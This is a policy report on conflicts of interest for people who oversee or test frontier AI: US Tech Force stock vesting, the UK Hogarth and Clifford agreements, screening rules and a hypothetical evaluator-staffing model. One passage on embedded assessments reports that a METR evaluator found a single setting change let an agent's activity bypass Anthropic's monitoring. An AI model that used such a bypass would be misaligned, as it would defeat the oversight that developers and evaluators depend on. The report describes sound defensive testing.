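No public account places any of these officials in AI oversight. The housing department wants Tech Force engineers to modernize its systems, and the Pentagon recruits through its own branch of the programme (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches 'War Force' initiative to onboard tech talent*). According to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*, the programme's listed projects include using AI in government but not evaluating frontier models. However, the institute thinks evaluation would fit the programme well and attract good recruits. If OPM took that advice, an evaluator could test AI models while on leave from a company that makes them.

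### The ban on outside pay

Section 209 of title 18 of the United States Code makes it a crime for an executive branch employee to accept pay for her government work from anyone but the government. Whoever pays her also breaks the law, and both can face a fine or prison.

Technology companies pay many employees partly in restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that vest, or become the employee's property, in instalments. An employee who resigns typically loses whatever has not vested. If she takes leave to join Tech Force instead, her shares may keep vesting while she works for the government, and OPM asked the Justice Department whether that was illegal outside pay.

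The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209 to Continued Receipt* (2026) analyses a hypothetical employer, Company A, a large, publicly traded technology company with a diversified business and several government contracts, including one with Agency Y. In December 2024 the company awarded an employee stock units that vest every quarter for three years, as long as he stays with the company. In January 2026 he begins a 12-month leave to work at Agency Y.

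Four of his twelve instalments vest before he joins the government, four while he is there and four after he returns. If the whole award was worth $600,000 and the share price stayed the same, he would receive $200,000 in shares during his year in government, and another $200,000 would depend on his going back.

The shares are illegal only if there is "an intentional, direct link" between them and his government work. To decide that, the lawyers considered six factors:

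- whether the company and the agency have substantial dealings with each other
- whether the employee can influence the government on the company's behalf
- whether the company has said that it means to pay him for government service
- whether the circumstances suggest another motive
- whether people outside government would receive the same payment
- whether the company distributes it on a basis unrelated to government service

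Company A lets staff take leave for illness, children and other reasons, and their shares vest in the same way. The lawyers would have preferred evidence that it had also granted leave for jobs outside government, but did not require it. They were stricter about benefits given only to staff on government leave, such as continued health insurance, because these could look like pay for government service. The timing of the shares did not raise this concern because the company had set the amounts and dates before anyone discussed a government job.

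The lawyers concluded that Company A awarded the shares to reward past work and keep the employee. They drew on a 1976 opinion about White House Fellows, who spend a year in government. Under that opinion, an employer could count the year towards a fellow's seniority, which might earn him longer holidays later, but ordinarily could not give him several weeks of paid holiday for the year itself. The lawyers concluded that the vesting shares were also permitted, but admitted that this was a closer question.

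New awards are riskier. The lawyers warned that granting shares to an employee during his government service could create an illegal link in some circumstances, and they declined to say how they would treat a discretionary grant made shortly after the company nominated him. They advised OPM to have companies make any discretionary grants before deciding whom to nominate. A company's assurance that it isn't paying for government service is weak evidence, since hardly any company would admit to doing so.

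They concluded that the vesting does not violate section 209 "as a facial matter", meaning that the arrangement is lawful in general but could still be illegal on the facts of a particular case.

### What the opinion assumes about recusal

The lawyers' answer on the first two factors depends heavily on recusal. Company A does business with Agency Y, so having an employee inside the agency could be useful to the company. The lawyers reasoned that he would have little chance to influence the agency on Company A's behalf if he stayed out of matters affecting the company's finances.

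The Office of Legal Counsel did not examine whether a Tech Force member could stay out of matters affecting his company. The Office of Personnel Management had asked it to assume that members would be recused from "any matter affecting their origin company", and had told it that they would work on discrete technology projects and would not make policy. The Office of Legal Counsel left agencies to set suitable recusal policies, and did not describe how a gatekeeper would divert files from recused members or who would check compliance.

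Under Section 208, the criminal law on financial interests, this recusal is unusually hard to end. Selling his vested shares would not release him, because the company's interests still count as his own while he has a job there. The one-year limit for former employers does not apply, since he has not resigned. Unless he resigns from the company or gets a waiver, the screen has to last until his final day in government, after which he returns to the company with whatever he has learned.

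If the recusal failed, he could have broken section 208, and the lawyers would lose their main reason for discounting his influence. Keeping his shares would not automatically become illegal, because the other four factors might still favour him.

An older Pentagon exchange programme relies less on recusal. Under eCFR's *§ 241.8 Terms and conditions*, a company may keep paying an employee it lends to the Defense Department. In return, the department restricts what the employee can do. The Partnership for Public Service's *Trading Places* (2021) reports that participants may not see nonpublic information of business value. They also may not supervise the department's employees or do "inherently governmental" work unless the secretary requests it.

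Tech Force managers could hardly work under those terms, because OPM is hiring them to lead teams. When a matter affects a manager's company, someone else has to supervise her subordinates on it. The engineer who takes over may not be independent of her, because partner companies have promised to consider Tech Force members for jobs after their government service, and he may hope to work for her company in a year or two.

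### A frontier developer and a testing body

An official on leave from a frontier developer would fit the opinion much less well at an AI testing body than at an ordinary agency.

| What the opinion supposes | At an AI testing body |
|---|---|
| A large, listed company with a diversified business | Google fits; a young developer that sells little besides AI models does not |
| A junior employee with standard stock awards | Unlikely for an experienced evaluator |
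| A discrete technology project | Doubtful, since evaluators judge whether models are safe |
| No unusually close dealings between the company and the agency | Fails, because the body deals constantly with about five developers |
| Recusal from any matter affecting the company | Fails, unless the evaluator gives up most of the work |

The lawyers warned that a contract could be a problem if a small agency had committed much of its money to it, or if the contract brought in a large part of the company's revenue. The US testing center is small, but it may pay developers little or nothing for access to their models, so it might pass this test as worded.

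It would do worse on the broader factor, which covers any substantial pattern of dealings. In 2022 the same office approved a mortgage benefit that Stanford University gave to a professor on leave to work in government, partly because Stanford was one of the agency's 3,000 contractors and not among the 100 largest. A testing body's relationship with one of five developers is far closer, and the body's findings may influence whether that developer can release a model.

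In a footnote, the lawyers suggested that a company with an unusually strong relationship with an agency might refuse employees leave to work there. They called this a useful precaution, but not a legal requirement if the other safeguards were in place. Every frontier developer has such a relationship with the body that tests its models, so if all of them followed the suggestion, that body would have no staff on leave from frontier developers.

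OPM described the target employee as young and relatively inexperienced, so the lawyers who wrote the opinion did not consider the more complicated pay packages that top executives receive. Yet an OPM spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that the opinion would probably apply mainly to the managers. A manager may well have a standard stock award, but a senior AI researcher with an individually negotiated package would need separate advice.

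The lawyers also left out start-ups, because they often pay staff in shares to save cash and have less settled policies on pay and leave. Cognition AI, a start-up that makes AI coding tools, has nevertheless joined as a partner. OpenAI is harder to classify because it is far larger than a typical start-up but depends much more on one kind of product than Company A does.

The recusal would be the hardest condition to meet. A manager on leave from OpenAI who led the testing center's cyber team would face much the same limits as Christiano, because she would still be an OpenAI employee. She could do little beyond training colleagues and explaining published research.

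At the housing department, the same manager might only occasionally need to recuse herself. She could rebuild an old database of housing applications while someone else chose the department's AI supplier. A careful ethics official would also check that her design did not require features that only OpenAI offered. OPM's assumption is reasonable for that job, and most of the projects that Tech Force lists resemble it more than they resemble model testing.

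### The case for keeping the shares

The government argues that few experienced people would come if they had to give up their shares. Kupor (2026), the director of OPM, wrote in *Pounding the Rock at OPM* that nearly anyone worth recruiting from the private sector would have substantial deferred pay. He called forfeiting it "unworkable" and restructuring it complex. He also stressed that the opinion binds the executive branch, which reassures recruits because that branch includes federal prosecutors.

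He has a good point about section 209. The company promised the shares before the employee thought of joining the government, and losing them would be a heavy penalty for a year of public service. But the shares aren't only a reward for past work. In the Company A example, the last four instalments vest only if the employee stays with the company after his leave. The lawyers accepted that one purpose of such awards is to keep staff, and the employee still has that incentive while he is in government.

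A company could end this financial tie by letting a departing employee receive her shares early, so that she could resign and sell them. In 2002 the Office of Legal Counsel approved an arrangement that let an official receive stock early, partly because the company had made similar agreements with other former employees. However, if the company gives her the shares early because she is joining the government, they may count as a covered payment, which would bar her from specific-party matters involving that company for two years. Unlike an employee on leave, she could still work on general standards and on matters involving the company's rivals once she had sold the shares.

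Critics doubt that recusal can work for people who keep both their shares in an AI company and their job there. Richard Painter, a White House ethics lawyer under President George W. Bush, told Nextgov/FCW that section 208 is "where the danger is". He said the Bush administration would not have let someone advise the government on AI while holding AI stock, adding, "I am not going to have an ethics lawyer have to babysit you." He also acknowledged that it is hard to tell how easy recusal will be without knowing what recruits will do.

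Cynthia Brown, senior ethics counsel at Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), asked why the government was replacing its own technologists with people "who may still be beholden to an outside employer". The Trump administration had pushed more than 20,000 technologists out of government the year before. Brown argued that if companies have better people, those people should quit their jobs before joining the government. Her argument weakens the claim that the government has no alternative to employees on leave, at least for modernizing computer systems. It is less persuasive for frontier AI testing, because few of the technologists who left would have known how to do it.

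### Complaints and changes since March

In August 2026 CREW asked OPM's inspector general to investigate Kupor. Its *Request for investigation of OPM Director Scott Kupor’s financial conflicts of interest* (2026) alleges that he promoted the share-trading company Robinhood as a Tech Force partner while he owned its stock. He reported selling between $1.7 million and $3.5 million of it in June. Before CREW complained, an OPM spokesperson said his ethics review did not require him to sell, because OPM had no financial relationship with Robinhood.

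The inspector general does not appear to have published any findings. The complaint concerns Kupor's investments, so it is not evidence that anyone on leave from a company has broken a recusal. But the Justice Department relied on OPM's assurance that Tech Force members would stay out of their companies' affairs, and Kupor, OPM's director, now faces questions about whether he should have recused himself from part of the programme.

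The Office of Government Ethics has issued advisories in 2026 on gifts and financial disclosure, but apparently none on screening officials on leave from a company. Agencies therefore have to adapt rules written for officials who have left their old jobs.

*Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (Newhouse, 2026) reports on a House bill to help technology fellows stay in government after their terms. A permanent job would give a young engineer less reason to please the partner companies, but a manager on leave would still have to resign from her company to end her conflict of interest.

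OPM wants to send federal employees to work at companies for longer periods, and in November Kupor said that Tech Force would hold more recruitment drives for individual departments. If the Commerce Department gets one, it will have to decide whether its AI testing center may take people on leave from the developers whose models the center tests.

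## United Kingdom: conflict agreements for Ian Hogarth and Matt Clifford

The British government has handled senior appointees' ties to Anthropic in two ways. In 2023 it had Ian Hogarth, an early investor in the company, sell his shares when he became chair of what is now the AI Security Institute. In 2026 it allowed Matt Clifford, who chaired a public research funder, to take a job at Anthropic and relied on recusal to keep the two roles apart. Hogarth was still chair in May 2026. Clifford announced his resignation five days after his new job became public.

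### What Hogarth sold and what he kept

Hogarth had founded the start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural before the government put him in charge of its Foundation Model Taskforce in June 2023. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute and then, in February 2025, the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, a press release, he had agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) or safety tools for them. He settled the details with the permanent secretary, the department's most senior civil servant. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* summarizes the terms:

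| Interest | Terms |
|---|---|
| Shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera | Sold at their June 2023 value |
| Shares in Stability AI | No personal gain from them |
| Shares in Faculty | Sold, although the company was outside the taskforce's scope |
| Other declared investments, including his spouse's | No conditions, because the department considered them out of scope |
| Partnership in Plural | Keeps it, but stays out of decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the institute's scope |
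| Government purchases | Stays out if he has a financial interest in the company |
| Non-public information from the role | Does not share it with his outside interests |

The most unusual term fixed the sale price of Hogarth's Anthropic shares at their June 2023 value. Shares in a private company can take months to sell, and Hogarth was already running the taskforce. In an ordinary sale, he would have profited from any rise in Anthropic's value before he found a buyer, including one his own decisions had helped cause. The fixed price meant he had nothing to gain from such a rise or from delaying the sale.

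Selling probably cost Hogarth a great deal. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that Anthropic, worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, could soon be worth $900 billion. On those figures, a $10,000 stake would have grown to about $2.25 million, before allowing for dilution by new shares. Hogarth told the newspaper that selling was an "expensive" choice but the right one. The later gains went to the buyers, whom the department has not named. This leaves a small gap in disclosure, because a sale at an old price can be a valuable favour.

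Hogarth's recusals could be narrow because he had sold the shares that posed the most serious conflicts, including his stake in Anthropic. The published terms do not bar him from tests of Anthropic's models. Had he kept the stake, he would have had to withdraw from every test of those models and every comparison that included one, and the institute would have needed another chair for much of its work.

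Unlike an ordinary screen, the Plural term keeps Hogarth out of some private decisions rather than government ones, so that he cannot use what he learns at the institute to choose investments. It doesn't necessarily remove his financial interest, because he may still share in Plural's profits if one of those companies does well. An evaluator with a part-time job outside government might need the same rule.

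### Who decided, and who could check

Sarah Munby, then permanent secretary, told a House of Lords committee in October 2023 that she and Hogarth had gone through his direct and indirect holdings in detail (Munby, 2023). They were agreeing measures for each holding, depending on what the company did and what kind of stake he had. In practice, she therefore decided the doubtful cases, though she needed his agreement. The published terms do not mention an outside reviewer.

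She also promised regular checks as the taskforce's work changed. Those checks matter because a company irrelevant to the taskforce in 2023 might sell something the institute tests two years later.

Munby would not publish the signed statement, which she called commercially sensitive. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee questioned Hogarth in public and Munby in private. Its report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), found no suggestion that Hogarth's investments had influenced his appointment or government policy, but criticized the government for publishing too little about the measures and setting no deadline for confirming that they were complete. It recommended a public statement within six months of any such appointment.

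In Hogarth's case, that would have meant December 2023. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) first published his interests on 18 October 2024, 16 months after he started. It had published Clifford's declaration eight days earlier, while answering a freedom of information request about two officials who owned shares in Faculty. DSIT's *Response* (2024) to that request states that the department held no total for the conflicts it had identified in Clifford's work on the government's AI plan.

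Clifford's declaration is more informative than Hogarth's. It lists about 40 companies in which he had invested directly. Hogarth's names the companies in which his holdings required action, but not the holdings that the department cleared without conditions, so an outsider cannot judge whether the department was right to clear them.

### Clifford's earlier terms

Clifford became the prime minister's adviser on AI opportunities in January 2025, before he joined Anthropic, and worked under a detailed conflict agreement. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* sets out the conditions, some of them stricter than Hogarth's. Clifford had to stay out of every public procurement decision, whether or not he had an interest in the supplier. He could not make new investments in companies that mainly or significantly worked on AI, computing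 infrastructure or digital skills, and he needed the permanent secretary's consent to take any other job.

Clifford also had to try to sell his shares in Faculty, for no more than they were worth when he signed the agreement. If he could not sell them within six months, he and the department would decide what to do next. Hogarth's published terms include no such deadline.

The department did not expect Clifford's role as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) to conflict with his work as an adviser. He left the adviser's job in 2025, according to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*, but remained chair of ARIA.

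### The wall at ARIA

ARIA is a public agency that funds high-risk research in fields from neurotechnology to climate science. It does not regulate AI companies. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, citing the news site Sifted, reported that ARIA has commercial licences with Anthropic and other AI providers. Clifford's conflict therefore concerned purchases and research money. He had no say at ARIA over whether Anthropic's models were safe enough to release.

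Clifford's new job at Anthropic was managing director of international affairs, dealing with governments outside North America. Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns over role at Anthropic* described the job as full-time. Anthropic was therefore paying him to deal with governments including Britain's, which is responsible for ARIA.

The government had more than a month to prepare. McDonald (2026), the science minister, told Parliament that officials learned of Clifford's plan on 31 July. They assessed whether they could reduce the actual and perceived conflicts enough for him to stay, and in August they agreed terms with the department's interim permanent secretary. Clifford would withdraw from decisions that might be considered to benefit Anthropic, and safeguards would stop the company from profiting from information he obtained as chair.

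According to The Next Web, Anthropic said that Clifford neither took part in nor had sight of ARIA's commercial discussions with the company. ARIA's executives handled them behind an ethical wall, with outside lawyers. This goes further than recusal from meetings, because Clifford was not supposed to see the papers either.

The arrangement still had a weakness because a chair normally leads the board that oversees an agency's executives. The people negotiating with Anthropic would have known that the head of their board worked for the company. Outside lawyers could help them negotiate without changing who they reported to. Under the US screening template, when a subordinate takes over a recused official's matter, a different supervisor oversees the subordinate. Public accounts of the ARIA wall do not identify anyone in that role.

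### Five days in September

Clifford's new job became public on 2 September 2026. Two days later Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the minister for AI. In the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called his plan to keep both positions "a clear conflict of interest", because much of the research ARIA funds involves AI. She asked what safeguards protected ARIA's independence and its commercially valuable information, and what assessment officials had made before they agreed. She also asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious for recusal to resolve.

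On 6 September, Clifford decided to resign, and he announced it the next day. He said he did not want his job at Anthropic to become "a distraction" from ARIA's work, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. The two explanations are compatible, since a dispute with a parliamentary committee would distract from ARIA's work. Parliament never voted on the arrangement, and Onwurah's letter was the only published demand from a committee before he resigned.

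A second committee took up the case on the day of the announcement. In *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), the Business and Trade Committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asked how the department had considered the way the arrangement would look to Parliament and the public, and whether it would publish its assessments and advice. No answer to his letter appears to be public.

McDonald replied to Onwurah on 18 September. Clifford was to remain chair until 6 November while the department began looking for a successor, under a new set of terms:

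- He stays out of discussions and decisions that might bring Anthropic a disproportionate benefit, even indirectly.
- He does not use information from ARIA to help Anthropic, and ARIA does not share sensitive information about the company or the AI sector inappropriately.
- ARIA and Anthropic agree no partnerships during the period, and he sees no papers about possible ones.
- He does not use the chair to promote Anthropic's interests, fundraising or public profile.
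- He reports any public position taken by Anthropic that might conflict with his duties as chair.

ARIA had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was using these measures, and its chief executive had to brief the whole board on them. Both steps improve on a private understanding between the chair and a few officials. A board member who knows the terms can object when the chair starts to comment on a restricted subject.

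The scope of Clifford's recusal depends heavily on the word "disproportionate". If ARIA paid to train more AI researchers, every developer that hires them might benefit, so he could probably take part, but he could not if it funded research on a method that Anthropic used and its rivals did not. The US audit regulator has a similar exception for decisions that affect a former employer no more than comparable firms. Somebody at ARIA had to predict who would benefit from early research, which is hard even for people with no stake in the outcome.

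The ban on partnerships is easier to enforce because there is no negotiation to screen Clifford from. ARIA could probably go two months without a new agreement with one supplier. McDonald did not mention the licence ARIA already had.

McDonald's letter answered Onwurah's questions about safeguards, but it did not include the original assessment or answer her question about the limits of recusal. McDonald expressed confidence in the interim terms but asked officials to consider stronger procedures for conflicts across the department.

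### Did the wall fail?

Nobody has alleged that Clifford did anything improper, and The Next Web reported that both ARIA and Anthropic said the wall had worked. Both had an interest in saying so, and the arrangement was only a few weeks old, so their assurances don't show that it would have worked for years. There is no evidence that the wall failed in operation, but MPs were not persuaded that one person could hold both jobs.

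The resignation also shortened the conflict without ending it immediately, since Clifford would hold both positions for another two months under McDonald's terms. If recusal could not protect ARIA at all, he should have left at once. The government evidently thought recusal was adequate for a short handover, and the terms for that period were easier to check because ARIA had to report on them.

It might have helped if officials had released the August terms on the day Clifford's job became public. Instead, Onwurah had to ask for them, and McDonald's account came 11 days after the resignation announcement. ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2025) would not have supplied the missing information, because it lists directorships and other roles but leaves out personal shareholdings, which members disclose only privately.

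Secrecy cannot fully explain the difference, because Hogarth's full terms stayed private for much longer and he kept his post. The public knew from the start that he would sell his shares in companies building foundation models. Most people can understand that promise without reading an agreement, and once he has sold the shares, nobody has to check each meeting for that financial interest. Clifford's promise to stay out of certain decisions needed checking for as long as he held both jobs.

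The government could have published records of which matters Clifford actually stayed out of, as well as the terms of his conflict agreement. Peter Mandelson's case shows why such records are useful. He kept a stake in the consultancy Global Counsel while ambassador to Washington. In the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Dame Emily Thornberry comments on Mandelson papers* (2026), the committee's chair was still asking which meetings officials had kept him out of and what information they had withheld from him. The government has announced a new policy on conflicts in appointments, but a list of measures alone would not answer her questions.

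Seniority only partly explains the difference between the two arrangements, since Hogarth and Clifford were both chairs. Hogarth's position was more sensitive because his institute tests Anthropic's models. The head of an organization is hard to screen, so Hogarth had good reason to sell, and officials should have been more cautious about relying on recusal at ARIA.

Clifford's continuing salary probably mattered most. Hogarth also kept an outside job, at Plural, but Plural is an investment fund, whereas Clifford's employer, Anthropic, was a frontier developer that did business with the agency he chaired. Selling shares would not have solved this, because he would still have owed Anthropic his loyalty and depended on it for income. The obvious equivalent of Hogarth's sale was to give up one of his jobs, as Clifford eventually did.

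There is a reasonable case for the original decision. Clifford had chaired ARIA since 2022, most of its research does not directly concern Anthropic's products, and part-time chairs often have other jobs. Recusal might well have been enough if he had joined a company with one small contract. It was much less suitable for someone whose job was to represent an AI developer to governments, because a minister meeting him might not know which organization he was speaking for.

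Such an arrangement would be even harder to justify at a testing body. ARIA could postpone new partnerships with Anthropic until its chair had left, but a testing body cannot wait two months to work on a new model. A chair who stayed out of all model evaluations, as Paul Christiano does at the US testing center, would have little left to oversee.

### Staff who came from developers

Much less is public about the institute's ordinary staff. In the government's reply to the Lords committee, Donelan (2024), then technology secretary, wrote that everyone joining the institute's research unit must declare any conflicts of interest. Staff then handle those conflicts under a process the permanent secretary has agreed. At the time, the institute had recruited 30 technical experts, including leading figures from industry.

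The institute does not appear to have published that process, a standard screening period or how many staff it keeps off particular tests. It may well have sensible private rules, but outsiders cannot check them, as with the EU's AI Office.

Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Lords committee, wrote that measures against regulatory capture, meaning undue industry influence over public bodies, had to "go beyond declaring interests", according to Computer Weekly's *Lords say government must ‘go beyond’ current approach to LLMs*. When an evaluator declares to the institute that she used to work at Google, her manager still has to decide what she may work on and for how long.

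In a further letter, Donelan (2024) replied that the government had brought in technical experts, including people from leading AI companies, without compromising its impartiality. She added that the institute "is not a regulator" and would not determine regulation. The institute therefore has a fair reason not to copy every rule that binds a bank examiner, but it should still have a screen. Security experts widely cited its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model, so a biased test could influence customers and governments even though the institute cannot fine anyone.

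Hogarth's agreement would be only a partial model for staff hired from AI developers. An evaluator could sell her shares on similar terms, but she would also be running tests herself and might know her old employer's secrets. The published terms restrict what Hogarth may disclose to his outside interests, but they don't cover what a recruit may tell the institute about a former employer.

Privacy is an obstacle to publishing individual agreements. The department already withholds the names of officials below the senior civil service when it answers freedom of information requests. The institute could instead publish its standard screening period and state in each test report how many of the testers had recently worked for the model's developer, without naming them.

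## What the cases share, and what a screen costs an agency with five developers

British officials negotiated separate terms for Hogarth and Clifford, while law firms, bank supervisors and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) apply standing rules to everyone they hire. The table compares these arrangements and shows what happened when they came under strain.

| Case | Tie covered | Period | Files barred | Who enforces | Rivals' files barred? | Under pressure |
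|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law firms | Former client | No fixed end | Same or related matter | Courts, if the other side objects | No | Courts rejected late screens and some in small firms |
| US federal employees | Employer in the past year | One year from resignation | Specific-party matters involving that employer | Her agency | No | Commerce Department replaced Burns within days |
| Federal Reserve examiners | Bank that employed her in the past year | One year, or longer if the Reserve Bank decides | Examinations of that bank and its affiliates | Reserve Bank | No | Three of four Reserve Banks had no check before new assignments |
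| PCAOB inspectors | Employer, client or partner from the past five years | One year from joining | Decisions likely to affect them materially | PCAOB | No | A former Deloitte auditor leaked KPMG's inspection list |
| EMA experts | Drug company job in the past three years | Three years | That company's medicines | EMA | Only as leader, and only for the same condition | Rewrote its policy after the Hopveus judgment |
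| EU AI panel | Current work for any AI provider | Two-year term | All panel work | European Commission | Yes | No public test yet |
| Paul Christiano | Seat on the OpenAI Foundation's board | While he holds both posts | OpenAI matters and all model evaluations | Nobody named | Yes | No reported breach |
| US Tech Force | Job she is on leave from | Her whole time in government | Every matter affecting her company | Each agency | Only if her company is affected | No known case in AI oversight |
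| Ian Hogarth | Shares in AI companies | Until sold | Purchases from companies in which he has an interest | Permanent secretary | No | Kept his post |
| Matt Clifford | Job at Anthropic | While he held both jobs | Decisions that might benefit Anthropic | ARIA and its department | No | Announced his resignation after five days |

The standing rules for former employees last between one and three years and mostly cover one company. The arrangements that also cover rivals' files mainly apply to current ties, such as Christiano's. The EMA restricts former employees slightly more than the others do, but only when they would lead an assessment.

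Most of these organizations police themselves. Law firms and the EMA have also had to defend their arrangements in court against parties who stood to lose. In *Cheng* and the Hopveus case, the judges cared how the arrangement looked to outsiders, although nobody had proved misconduct.

Nobody in these cases caught a screened recruit helping her former employer. The problems were a leak to a different firm, late paperwork, a political quarrel and MPs who did not believe one person could hold two jobs. This is only mildly reassuring, because few of the organizations publish who stayed out of which file, and an evaluator who stops looking for flaws too early leaves no evidence of having done so.

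Screens caused the least difficulty where someone else could take over the work. The New York Reserve Bank could assign a former Citigroup employee to any of eight other teams. An AI testing body can estimate how easily it could do the same by counting its staff.

### An invented agency with 40 evaluators

A hypothetical testing body has 40 evaluators, 30 of whom came from the five frontier developers. The developers supplied 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 of them. The remaining 10 evaluators came from universities and elsewhere and have no ties to any developer. The figures are invented because no real testing body appears to publish its staff's previous employers in this detail.

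Suppose all 30 are still within their screening periods. The agency keeps each of them off every file that involves her former employer, and it authorizes no exceptions.

| File | Evaluators who may work on it |
|---|---|
| Test of a model from the smallest source of hires | 38 |
| Test of a model from the largest source | 30 |
| Comparison of the two largest sources | 22 |
| Comparison of the three largest sources | 16 |
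| Comparison of all five developers | 10 |
| Any of these files, if the screen also covers competitors | 10 |
| Testing standard for all frontier developers | 40 |

The agency can staff a file on a single company, since even the worst case leaves three-quarters of its employees eligible. Comparisons are much harder to staff because each additional company excludes another group, and a ranking of all five leaves only the employees who never worked for a developer.

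Because all five developers compete, a rule that covered a former employer's competitors would leave the same 10 people to handle every file. The other 30 could still help write general standards, at least under US rules, but they could not test any frontier model.

The agency loses more than the number of people barred suggests, because a former employee may be the person who knows most about the model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how an evaluator from METR, an independent testing organization, spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting could let an agent's activity bypass the monitoring entirely. It noted that some weaknesses would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without technical knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

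A former Anthropic engineer might have known where to look on her first day, but she might have had to break a promise of confidentiality to tell the agency. Part of this knowledge would therefore be unavailable to the agency even without a screen.

### How the screening period changes the figures

An established agency would not have 30 newcomers at once. Suppose instead that it hires at a steady rate, that everybody stays for the same number of years, L, and that the screening period, T, is no longer than L. Lengths of service then range evenly from zero to L, so a fraction T/L of the staff are still in their first T years. If a share f of the staff came from developers, whatever their length of service, the screen bars a share fT/L of the whole office from a five-company file. The share available is therefore:

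1 − fT/L

If three-quarters of the staff come from developers (f = 0.75) and staff stay for three years (L = 3), a one-year screen leaves 75 percent available and a two-year screen leaves 50 percent. When everyone is new, 25 percent are available.

An agency can have enough available evaluators on average and still be short of them in one subject. Suppose the 40 evaluators cover ten subjects, with four specialists in each. If a screen has a one-in-four chance of barring each specialist, independently of the others, the chance that it bars all four in a given subject is 0.25⁴, or about 0.4 percent.

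| Situation | Available for a five-company file | Chance that a given subject has nobody | Chance that at least one of ten subjects has nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year screen | 30 of 40 | 0.4% | 4% |
| Two-year screen | 20 of 40 | 6% | 48% |
| Everyone new | 10 of 40 | 32% | 98% |

On these assumptions, a second year of screening removes another ten people from every five-company file and creates about an even chance that some subject has no specialist available. An agency should therefore adopt a two-year screen only if it has a reason that applies to most of its recruits. Otherwise, it could extend the period for the few with unusually close ties. The EMA's three-year period would screen each recruit for their entire stay, so it would have the same effect here as an office full of newcomers.

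The assumption of independence is the weakest one. Agencies often hire a whole team at once, and an agency that hired its four cyber specialists from developers in the same month would have nobody available for a five-company cyber test until the following year. If the specialists stayed for three years, a one-year screen would leave that gap for a third of their time in government. The agency could avoid the gap by spreading the hiring over two or three years, or by hiring at least one specialist in each subject from outside the developers.

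Shorter stays also reduce the number of evaluators available. If evaluators leave after two years, as people on a "tour of duty" might, 25 of the 40 are available under a one-year screen, instead of 30. A two-year screen would keep the developers' former employees off five-company files for their whole stay. Fast growth has a similar effect. In an agency that doubles in size every year and loses nobody, half the staff are always in their first year, so a one-year screen again leaves 25 in every 40 available.

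A gap between jobs shortens the screen if the screening period starts at resignation, as it does for US federal employees. If every recruit took three months off before joining, nine months of the screen would remain, and the available share would rise from 75 to 81 percent.

### Redesigning the work

An agency can also change how it does the comparison, so that fewer people have a conflict or the conflicts matter less. The table gives a rough judgment of how far seven such changes would reduce each of the four risks.

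| Change | Favouritism | Hostility and bias against rivals | Secrets | Public doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the comparison by company | Reduced | Little change | Little change | Slightly reduced |
| Hide the model's identity | Reduced in grading | Reduced in grading | Little change | Reduced, if outsiders can check |
| Separate measurement from decision | Slightly reduced | Reduced | Little change | Reduced |
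| Use mixed teams | Reduced | Reduced | Worse | Slightly reduced |
| Authorize conflicted staff and publish it | No change | No change | No change | Reduced |
| Apply stricter rules to leaders | Reduced | Reduced | Slightly reduced | Reduced |
| Borrow staff without ties | Reduced | Reduced | Worse | Reduced |

Splitting up a case helps staffing the most. If the agency divides a five-company comparison into five tests, one for each developer, and assigns each test to people who never worked for that developer, 30 to 38 evaluators can work on each one, even when everyone is new. Only the test design and the final ranking have to stay with the 10 people who have no ties to any of the five.

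This works only if the testers have little freedom to change the rules as they go. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a set of proposals for private bodies that evaluate AI, recommends that evaluators record their questions, methods and required evidence before testing begins, and justify any later changes. Their reports would separate the results of planned tests from exploratory findings. A ranking could then use only the planned results.

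A fixed test plan would stop an evaluator from redefining success halfway through, but it would not stop her from trying harder to break a rival's model than her former employer's. Frontier testing also depends on improvisation. An attack invented on the third day may reveal the most dangerous weakness, and the agency would have to try it on all five developers' models before it could compare them fairly.

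### Hiding which model it is

If evaluators did not know whose model they were testing, their old jobs would matter less. Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, tested this kind of blinding on AI models that grade other models' answers. Seven models graded answers to 58 questions, once without the name of the model that had written each answer and once with it.

On factual questions, the name made almost no difference. Only one of 18 pairings of a grader with an author showed a shift significant at the usual 5 percent level, about what chance alone would produce. The effects were larger on political questions, but some of those results rest on as few as nine answers. The graders were also machines, without the old friendships and grudges that human evaluators can have, so this is weak evidence about how people would judge.

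Removing the model's name may not hide its identity. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) trained a simple statistical classifier to identify which of eight models, each from a different family, had written a text. It was right 81 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for random guessing. Paraphrasing the whole text and removing its formatting and punctuation still left accuracy at 56 percent.

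Those figures are for one response at a time. A tester who reads hundreds of responses from the same model has far more evidence, and a former employee may recognize her old company's style without any software. Models from the same family were harder to tell apart. For pairs of Llama models, accuracy was between 61 and 72 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It may therefore be easier to hide which version of a company's model is under test than to hide which company made it.

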